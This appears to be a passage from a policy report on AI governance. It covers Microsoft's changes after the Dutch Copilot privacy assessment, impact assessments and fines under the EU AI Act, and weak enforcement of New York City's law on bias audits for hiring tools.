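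Microsoft made firm promises on retention and documentation. It would keep personal data in its diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, except for security and legal purposes. It would also publish more detail about its background data and write a guide to reading its replies to access requests. On accuracy, it promised only to discuss an approach, investigate options and share "insights". De Ranitz later wrote for the company in *Microsoft Update* that it had met the commitments ahead of the deadline and that all its commercial customers would benefit.

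| Concern | What Microsoft did | What it left to the institutions |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot see all their data | Explained its replies to access requests | Help staff and students who make requests |
| Background data are unclear | Published more about their types and purposes | Choose privacy-friendly settings and block web search through Bing |
| Microsoft keeps diagnostic data too long | Set a limit of 18 months | Delete the account or stop using the service to end it sooner |
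| Answers contain wrong or incomplete statements about people | Promised interface changes that encourage checking | Write a policy, train users, monitor quality, collect complaints |

Most of the changes that outsiders can see are therefore explanations and policies. The product itself may have changed more, since Microsoft has kept some of its measures confidential. The assessors learned that Microsoft kept the data for up to 18 months, and then found that period too long.

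### The revised findings

SURF published its update in September 2025. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reports nine low risks and two medium ones, both of which had been rated high in December 2024. One is that Copilot generates inaccurate or incomplete personal data, and the other is the 18-month retention period. SURF no longer advised against Copilot altogether, but told institutions to exercise restraint and weigh the risks of each type of use.

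The nine risks were low only if the institutions took the recommended measures, so the rating depended partly on their future behavior. SURF asked them to forward copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data, which would provide some evidence.

Incomplete answers were a concern because Microsoft had added a filter against "workplace harms" that customers could not switch off or adjust and, according to PPC Land, had published four sentences about its purpose. Writing for Microsoft, Kimmijser (2026) explains in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that the filter keeps the model from judging employees on the basis of their workplace communications, and that the company introduced it in dialogue with works councils. But a personnel officer who asks for a summary of a harassment complaint needs to know whether the filter has removed part of it. Proper documentation would solve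 most of this problem without weakening the protection.

SURF planned to reassess Copilot after six months and warned that the medium risks might become high if Microsoft did too little. Kimmijser reported on 27 May 2026 that the latest reassessment by SURF and SLM Rijk left the advice unchanged and both risks at medium, where they had been for eight months.

Microsoft says that Copilot supports people and does not decide for them, so users must check its output for accuracy. De Ranitz calls this a shared responsibility. It is reasonable to expect a university to train its staff, but the experiments on AI literacy give little reason to expect that trained staff will catch most errors. Inaccurate output is therefore the least well controlled of the original four risks, and also the most likely to hurt somebody directly.

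### Why a product assessment is not enough

De Ranitz describes the Dutch DPIA as an overarching assessment that helps each institution carry out its own. A university that lets staff use Copilot to draft course descriptions has little to add to it, but one that wants Copilot to summarise students' requests for extra exam time, which often mention an illness, has to assess that use itself.

Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) is a DPIA of the same product by two Danish state agencies. It has 245 pages, had reached its second version within three months, and covers help with citizens' cases among other uses. The Dutch review is also more than 200 pages long. Public bodies could share the assessment of the product and spend their own time assessing how they use it.

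SLM Rijk also tried to assess Copilot's effect on rights other than privacy. The law did not require this, but the team wanted experience with a Dutch method, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. It stopped before finishing because the method was poorly suited to a general-purpose system, and decided to seek guidance from the Commission's AI Office and the national regulator. It is hard to say whose rights a product affects before knowing what people will use it for.

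### Who owes a fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a FRIA only for high-risk uses, which avoids most of this difficulty. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as schools, hospitals and housing associations, must carry one out when they deploy an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. So must any deployer that uses such a system to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

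A municipality that uses an assistant to rank job applicants will therefore have to carry out a FRIA, while a logistics company that does the same will not, though it will still need a DPIA. Rejected applicants lose as much in both cases. Public bodies have a stronger duty to justify themselves to citizens, which is a fair reason to ask more of them but a weak reason to exempt large private employers from the FRIA.

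The Commission's draft guidelines on classification could bring back the difficulty the Dutch review ran into. If an assistant sold for every purpose is high-risk from the start, a municipality might have to complete a FRIA before it lets staff use the assistant for letters. It would then have to describe every process that might involve the assistant, and SLM Rijk gave up at roughly that step.

### A municipality that sorts benefit claims

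Suppose a Dutch municipality receives 2,500 claims for income support a year. It wants its assistant to read them and sort them into three piles: probably entitled, needs checking, and probably not entitled. Caseworkers will make the decisions, starting with the first pile.

Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The municipality can't rely on the exception for preparatory work, because the assistant evaluates claimants' personal circumstances, which amounts to profiling. A system that only checked whether the required documents were attached would probably not count as high-risk. If the assistant's maker has excluded its use for evaluating eligibility, the municipality may become the provider as well as the deployer. The same may happen to an employer that uses an assistant to rank applicants.

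| What Article 27 requires | The municipality's answer | Would a typical DPIA contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The assistant sorts each new claim and a caseworker decides | Yes |
| How long and how often | Every working day, with a review after a year | Partly |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants, their partners and children, and people who write poor Dutch | Claimants yes, families and groups less often |
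| The specific risks of harm to them | Valid claims wait in the last pile while the rent falls due, or caseworkers refuse them | Partly |
| How human oversight will work | The caseworker reads the claim before she sees the pile, and can move it | Only as far as the GDPR's rule on automated decisions requires |
| What it will do if harm occurs | Emergency payments, a complaints desk, a named manager who can stop the system | Rarely |

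The FRIA adds most in the lower rows. If a valid claim lies in the last pile for six weeks, the family may fall behind with the rent, even though nobody has leaked or falsified any data. A DPIA could cover this harm, since the GDPR refers to people's "rights and freedoms" in general. In practice, though, assessors tend to focus on data, as with all four high risks in the Copilot report.

The DPIA alone might rule out the plan in this case. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note from the information security service for Dutch municipalities, advises against using Copilot for sensitive categories of data, such as health data, and recommends restraint with other personal data. According to the note, most municipalities do not label their documents by sensitivity. Claims for income support regularly mention illness, so a municipality that followed this advice would have to choose another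 tool or leave the sorting to people.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Under the original Article 27, a FRIA was to "complement" an existing DPIA. The amendment allows the deployer to refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, so the municipality can describe its process once. This saves work and does not harm claimants, as long as the office still fills in the FRIA rows that its DPIA does not cover.

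The AI Office must develop a questionnaire template, including an automated tool, and the template must allow these cross-references. The amendment sets no deadline for the template, and no final version seems to have appeared as of early December 2026, a year before the duty starts. A municipality that wants to begin now can use the list in Article 27, which is short and fairly clear.

After the assessment, the municipality must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. It does not need the authority's approval, and no assessment result prohibits use under Article 27. The GDPR is stricter because an organisation must consult the data protection authority before proceeding if a high risk remains. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This would help small municipalities, although the text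 does not make clear whether they may rely on a neighbouring municipality's assessment.

### Registering the use

The Act also requires public authorities to register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database. The municipality must register itself, select the system from the providers' entries, and add summaries of its FRIA and DPIA. If the provider has not registered the system, the municipality may not use it and must tell the provider or distributor. Most of the database will be public, but entries on police and migration will not.

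The registration duty, like the right to an explanation, will have little practical effect before December 2027. A public authority using an older system may have until August 2030 to comply.

Private deployers have no duty to register. A claimant, a journalist or a local councillor will be able to look up whether the municipality sorts claims with AI and what it wrote about the risks, but an applicant rejected by the logistics company has to rely on the company's own notice. Registration may be the more useful half of the regime, because a summary that the public can read is harder to leave empty than an unpublished form. However, the municipality writes the summary itself, and nobody has to check it before publication.

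### Whether assessments change decisions

*Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, a literature review by Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), found 45 studies, only four of them quantitative, and described the evidence as contradictory and often weak in method. Employers can't use this evidence to estimate how likely a DPIA is to improve a project.

*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) explains some of the variation. It compares two American programmes that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The same law required a privacy assessment of both, but the Department of Homeland Security took the task seriously while the State Department treated it as a formality. The paper attributes the difference largely to Homeland Security's privacy experts, who had standing within the department, and to scrutiny from outside. Two cases prove little,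 but SURF also had such experts and outside scrutiny.

Canada has tried to make the assessment form affect how a system may be used. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before automating decisions about the public, and to publish the result. They answer an online questionnaire, and their score places the system on one of four levels. Under the original rules, decisions could be fully automated at the two lowest levels, but a person had to make the final decision at the two highest.

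A weakness of the scoring is that departments can lower their risk score with safeguards they report themselves. The questionnaire awards points for safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of them gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system with a score of 55% belongs on the third level, but the reduction moves it to the second, where a person no longer has to make the decision. Some of the safeguards are real improvements, but some consist of consultations and documented procedures. No study seems to have counted the projects that departments dropped or redesigned because of their score. The public record would hardly show them, since departments mostly publish assessments of systems they intend to use.

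The most instructive case for the municipality is Amsterdam's model for selecting welfare applications for further investigation, which Guo, Geiger and Braun describe in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the model. Amsterdam still ran a pilot on real applications in 2023. The model was biased against different groups than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding problems. The city stopped the project.

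Amsterdam did nearly everything that a FRIA asks for, but it ended the pilot because of results from real applications, not because of the paperwork or the objections. Ending it also took an administration willing to abandon work it had paid for. Article 27 does not require a trial on real applications. A municipality could fill this gap by first having the assistant sort old claims and comparing the results with what caseworkers decided. This would show where they disagreed but not who was right, so somebody would have to reread those claims.

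### What gave SURF leverage

With one piece of advice, SURF could affect Copilot sales to a whole sector, and SLM Rijk could affect sales to central government. The stated purpose of Holeček's letter was to enable SLM Rijk "to advise positively to its constituents". Computable reported that SURF would withdraw its negative advice if Microsoft dealt with the four high risks.

Testing and publication probably strengthened this. The consultants could ask about particular empty fields and data, and a supplier can't answer such questions with general marketing material. SLM Rijk had no concrete commitment when the report came out in December 2024, but a few months later it had a list with a deadline. This suggests that polite requests alone had not been enough, though it doesn't prove that publication made the difference, because the two sides had already agreed to talk.

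Even so, the buyers got much less on accuracy than on documentation. A supplier can easily explain what a data field contains, but no supplier can make a language model stop inventing facts about people by a given date. The retention period is harder to excuse, since a shorter one seems technically possible.

The logistics company, with 600 employees, is too small to make Microsoft renegotiate its data retention or to pay consultants for a 200-page report. It still benefits from the Dutch review, because Microsoft's changes apply to all commercial customers and the report is public. The report covers the education licence, so the company has to check whether its own version has the same settings. If it uses another assistant, it may find no comparable report. Kimmijser writes that Copilot is the only AI product in the Netherlands with a full DPIA.

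Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template for public bodies that broadly follows a sample from the Irish data protection authority. Microsoft also has a version for private companies. The company developed a related kit of GDPR documents in consultation with the Bavarian and Hessian data protection authorities, according to heise online's *Microsoft releases privacy aids for M365 and Copilot*. These documents help customers describe where data go, but customers remain legally responsible, and a supplier's template is unlikely to lead them to conclude that the supplier keeps data too long.

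Small organisations also lack staff. *Onderzoek security- en governanceoplossingen en AI* (2026), a survey by SLBdiensten, a Dutch purchasing organisation for schools, found that capacity and complexity were bigger obstacles than technology and that schools wanted clear assessments and direction. An association of hauliers could give its members both by commissioning one assessment for all of them, with a recommendation that depends on what the supplier does. This would work only if enough members were prepared to follow a negative recommendation.

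Until then, the logistics company mainly has control over its own settings. It can take the facts about the product from the Dutch report and use its own DPIA to decide which mailboxes and folders the assistant may search. It can also leave a connection switched off until the supplier has answered its questions, as SURF told the universities to do.

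## Whether such duties are obeyed: New York's hiring law and supervision in Europe

SURF could influence Microsoft because a whole sector was waiting for its advice. Nobody has similar influence over the logistics company when its recruiter ranks applicants. Whether the company warns the applicants depends on how conscientious its managers are and how likely an authority is to find out if it doesn't.

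The duties in Article 26 do not take effect for another year, so the best evidence on how employers respond to such duties comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants.

### How the New York law works

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion, if the result counts heavily enough in the decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications it assesses. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer has to offer one only where other law requires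 it, such as for a disabled applicant.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose the logistics company's recruiter worked in New York and had 200 applicants, 120 men and 80 women. If the assistant's best ten are seven men and three women, it has selected 5.8% of the men and 3.75% of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.64. With six men and four women, both rates would be 5% and the ratio would be 1. Because one candidate can change the ratio this much, the result from a single vacancy is weak evidence, and the city lets employers that use the same tool pool their data.

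Under the four-fifths rule, American employment authorities treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.64 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination case. The audit also does not cover age. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled with the federal employment authority, which had accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60.

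New York's hiring law is the closest thing to a completed test of the duties the AI Act will place on employers. It binds the organisation that uses the tool, which has usually rented it from a vendor and never seen the training data. It also requires notice to the people affected, much as Article 26 will, and it has applied long enough for researchers and state auditors to check the results. Unlike the New York law, the AI Act does not require deployers to arrange a bias audit, because testing a high-risk system for bias is the provider's job.

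### What 391 employers had posted

In the autumn of 2023, about four months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined job seeker might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both in a form that matched the researchers' reading of the law.

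The true figures may be somewhat higher. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. Follow-up emails to the employers also revealed two audits the students had missed. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the result may not hold for warehouses or shops.

Most of the notices and audits that employers had posted would have been of little use to applicants. Employers had put them in page footers, FAQs or downloadable files, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Students often gave up after clicking through 17 pages looking for a notice or 19 looking for an audit. The audits consisted mostly of tables, and none included enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply.

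### Deciding that the law does not apply

The count cannot show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its result alone, gives that result more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. Usually only the employer knows whether it uses a tool in one of these ways. If two companies ranked the same applicants with the same program, only one would owe an audit if its recruiters followed the ranking while the other's treated it as one factor among several, or said that they did.

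If the logistics company were in New York, the law would cover it, because its recruiter rejects 190 people based only on the ranking. Its managers could try to avoid the law by writing in the hiring procedure that the ranking counts no more than experience.

Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". An employer with no audit online may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool, have decided that its tool is out of scope, be waiting for an auditor, or have put the audit where nobody can find it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. SHRM, the American association for personnel managers, quotes Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor and author of a book on hiring algorithms, calling the law "absolutely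 toothless" because employers have so much discretion.

One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests that others did the same. A law can therefore change what employers do without leading to more audits. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since nobody audits the recruiters who do the work instead.

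Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, and the law does not specify whether a violation means a tool, an applicant or a job advert. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, the equivalent of one violation a day at the top rate. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published impact ratio below 0.8 could be evidence in it.

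The published audits fit this explanation. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several of these auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

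*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study showing that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Even an honest audit can miss discrimination by averaging across jobs. A tool that favours men for dispatching jobs and women for clerical jobs can have an overall impact ratio close to 1.

### What the city did about it

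New York relied mainly on applicants to complain to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, told the City Council that the DCWP had received few complaints, had been given no new resources for the law when it passed, and was not expert in AI or discrimination (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said it would continue with an "education-first approach". But few employers had posted a notice, and applicants can hardly complain about a tool they have never heard of.

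The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and benefits from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's. The department had never looked into why so few people complained.

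The department had also checked 32 companies and found one breach. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential breaches, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The department had not used its workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

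All 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits. The department was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, while those that had posted nothing faced little risk of being checked. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors found that it had this power and rarely used it.

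In its reply, the department denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those on better handling of complaints, help from the technology office and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why complaints were rare, to set up a way of finding breaches that doesn't rely on complaints, or to investigate all the potential breaches the auditors had found. Without the first two steps, it has no good basis for its view that most employers comply.

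The department has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In October he emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that he had more money, more staff and a new research division, and advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

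The rules still let employers decide whether they are covered. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists changes to the chapter that contains them, but these concern hidden fees, subscriptions, funeral prices and tax preparers. No substantial fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public by early December 2026.

### Who supervises an employer in Europe

The AI Act required every member state to name at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Denmark gave most of the work to its Agency for Digital Government, under a law that took effect that day. Italy chose its National Cybersecurity Agency in September 2025, Finland divided the task among existing regulators from January 2026, and Spain created a new agency called AESIA. In Germany, the government's bill of February 2026 assigned the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which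 had opened an advice desk for companies the previous summer.

A cybersecurity agency or network regulator that enforces the Act may know little more about discrimination in hiring than the business-licensing department that enforces New York's law. Unlike that law, the Act requires member states to give their authorities enough staff, including people who understand fundamental rights, but it is unclear whether governments will pay for them.

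Since 2 August 2026, national authorities have been able to demand documents from deployers, inspect their premises without warning and open cases without waiting for a complaint. The European Union's 2026 amendment also requires these authorities to pass relevant documents to equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights, and to obtain the documents from the employer if necessary. An equality body could therefore see the logistics company's records through the market surveillance authority, but only if it had a reason to ask, such as suspected discrimination.

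### Who supervises the assistant's maker

The company that makes the assistant may answer to a different authority. Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises assistants whose maker, or another company in its group, also developed the model. This appears to cover ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but probably not Microsoft 365 Copilot when it runs on OpenAI's models, in which case national authorities supervise it. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are built into the largest online platforms and search engines, or that are themselves classed as such services.

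The article has exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts, but none for employment. The AI Office would therefore decide whether ChatGPT as sold is a high-risk hiring system. A national authority supervises the logistics company, unless the company belongs to the same group as ChatGPT's maker.

Suppose one of the 190 rejected applicants complains in 2028. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but does not have to issue a decision. The German authority can check whether the company notified applicants, appointed a competent overseer and kept the logs. If it suspects a fault in the assistant itself, for instance because the maker never tested it for bias, it may send the AI Office a reasoned request to assess the matter, provided the office supervises that maker.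 The AI Office then has up to four months to state whether it will act. The amendment sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, and the vacancy will be filled long before it ends.

Once the AI Office starts to act against a maker, it can order the maker to give access to its system and explain it, search offices, question staff and make the maker's promises legally binding. It can enforce these orders with periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It must publish its decisions on breaches and name the parties, but the Act does not require publication of national decisions about employers. Unless national law provides for publication, other employers may never learn what a fined company did wrong.

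### Fines and the duties without one

Article 99 sets maximum fines for breaching some duties and leaves penalties for the rest to member states. The logistics company in the table has 600 employees and an annual turnover of €120 million, which should make it a small mid-cap.

| Breach | Maximum in the Act | Maximum for the logistics company |
|---|---|---|
| A banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million |
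| A deployer's duties under Article 26, or the transparency duties | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | €3.6 million |
| False or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | €1.2 million |
| AI literacy under Article 4 | None set | Depends on national law |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 | None set | The duty does not apply to it |

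The 2026 amendment lowered the second and third maximum fines for small mid-caps, which now pay no more than the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. For banned practices, only small and medium-sized firms have that protection. A company with 600 employees could therefore be fined more than a quarter of its turnover for inferring its dispatchers' emotions from their voices, though an authority would be unlikely to go that far because every fine must be proportionate.

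Articles 4 and 27 are not on the list of breaches that carry an EU-wide maximum fine. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, but these may be warnings. Enforcement may be weaker still for Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, because that duty falls largely on public bodies and each member state decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined. A municipality that uses AI to sort benefit claims without the assessment could receive nothing worse than a reprimand.

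The rules for makers are stricter. The AI Office may fine a maker under its supervision for breaching any applicable provision, whether or not Article 99 lists it. OpenAI could be fined up to 3% of its turnover if it took no measures to build AI literacy among its staff, while the logistics company's fine for the same failure would depend on what the German parliament had decided. Stricter treatment of makers can be defended, but for this duty the difference seems unintended.

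No authority seems to have taken public action against a deployer under the AI Act as of early December 2026. This is unsurprising after four months, with most deployer duties still a year away. The Commission has sent its first enforcement questions to AI developers.

Data protection authorities have already fined companies for managing people by algorithm. The Italian authority fined Foodinho, a delivery company owned by Glovo, €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024, in both cases partly because of automated decisions about its riders. These cases show that a European regulator can examine a company's management software and object to how it works. But Foodinho was a large platform that ran its whole business on one system, which is far easier to detect than a recruiter using a chat assistant.

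### What employers report, and what compliance costs

Surveys give a rough idea of how far employers have prepared. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of employees in 47 countries, 47% said they had received some AI training, and 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, found in 2025 that 23% of German companies with at least 20 employees had rules for using AI, up from 15% a year earlier. KPMG, which sells advice on AI governance, helped pay for the first survey, and Bitkom's members sell AI and related services.

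Both sponsors have some interest in results that make companies look unprepared, but respondents have an interest in looking prepared, so it is hard to tell whether the figures are too high or too low. The surveys also count policies and courses regardless of their content, so a one-line ban on ChatGPT would count as a rule just as a careful procedure for checking contract summaries would.

The main official estimate of costs comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. It put a provider's costs at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. It estimated that users of such systems, now called deployers, would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on the time needed for human oversight.

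At €60 an hour, that would buy between 83 and 133 hours of a manager's time. The head of dispatch could spend three hours on each of her 14 dispatchers and have time left over, but the municipality with 2,500 benefit claims would need more than 400 hours to give each claim ten minutes of attention. The estimate also predates ChatGPT and assumes that a company buys a finished high-risk system from a provider that has met its own obligations. An employer that becomes a provider itself would pay for both roles.

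Industry's figures were much higher. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The researchers whose cost data it used objected that it had misread the data. Neither side could observe real costs, and they still cannot for the high-risk duties.

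### The two systems compared

| | New York's Local Law 144 | The AI Act, for a private employer that ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What the public can see | An audit summary and a notice, if the employer posts them | Nothing that the employer has to publish |
| Who decides whether the duty applies | The employer, through the weight it gives the result | Mainly the provider, through the intended purpose |
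| Complaints | Mostly from applicants, through a hotline that misdirected them | From any person or organisation, to the national authority |
| Inspection without a complaint | Possible, seldom used | Possible since August 2026, no record yet |
| Penalty | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

New York requires more public disclosure than the EU. The Cornell students could count audits because New York's law requires employers to post them on public websites. Nobody could repeat their search in Europe, where an employer must notify only its staff and job applicants, and the EU database will not list private employers. Researchers would have to apply for jobs to find out whether employers give these notices.

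The Act leaves less room for self-classification, at least on paper. An employer can avoid New York's law by giving the tool's result less weight. That would not work under the Commission's draft guidelines, which treat a system that recommends applicants as high-risk even if recruiters are free to overrule it. Providers can still claim that a system falls under an exception in Article 6(3), but they must register the claim.

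Employers can also go unnoticed when their staff use general-purpose assistants. A vendor that rents recruitment software to a company may mention the law. A recruiter who uses such an assistant deals only with a chat window, and her managers may not know what she asks it, so the company can honestly say that it has no AI hiring system.

The logs could make up for this. From December 2027, an authority can demand to see the logs that companies must keep for high-risk systems. An inspector could search a sample for requests to rank or score people, which would answer the question that the Cornell students could not. New York's department had nothing comparable. But a company that maintains its assistant is not high-risk may have deleted the logs.

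The higher fines in Europe will matter only if employers expect someone to check. The Commission's lower estimate of the cost of oversight is €5,000 a year. If the fine were always the maximum of €3.6 million, a company that cared only about money would comply once its yearly chance of being fined exceeded about one in 700. With a more realistic fine of €50,000, the chance would have to exceed one in ten, and no labour market in Europe has inspections that frequent. Most employers also care about their reputation, their works council and the risk of being sued, so the calculation overstates how many would ignore the law. It does show that raising the maximum fine would achieve less than inspecting more often.

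### Too heavy or too weak

European companies have mostly complained about the burden. In July 2025, more than forty of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties by two years because the rules were unclear and overlapped. The legislators granted a sixteen-month delay and conceded in the amendment's preamble that the burden was "heavier than expected", which they attributed to the late arrival of standards and authorities. The complaint is stronger for a company that may unknowingly become a provider than for one that has to write a notice to its staff.

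Trade unions and civil society groups find the Act's protection too weak. The European Trade Union Confederation has asked for a separate directive on algorithmic systems at work because it considers the Act essentially product law, which informs workers but gives them no say. Critics also object that providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance. The Act serves unions better than the New York law in one respect, because a union can complain in its own name and protect the member who noticed the problem, whereas the New York law relies on individual applicants.

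The New York record supports the unions on enforcement. It gives less support to their demand for more duties, since new duties would suffer from the same lack of checks. It also confirms part of the companies' complaint, because employers that published an audit paid for it, exposed themselves to lawsuits, and were the only ones the department examined, while competitors that published nothing paid nothing.

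A small change would reduce this unfairness in both places. Every employer above a certain size could have to declare each year whether it uses AI to select or evaluate people, even if it doesn't. Wright and colleagues could draw no conclusion from a missing audit because New York's law did not require such a declaration. A company that declared no such use while its recruiter was pasting 200 CVs into an assistant would have made a false statement, and its chat logs could prove it.
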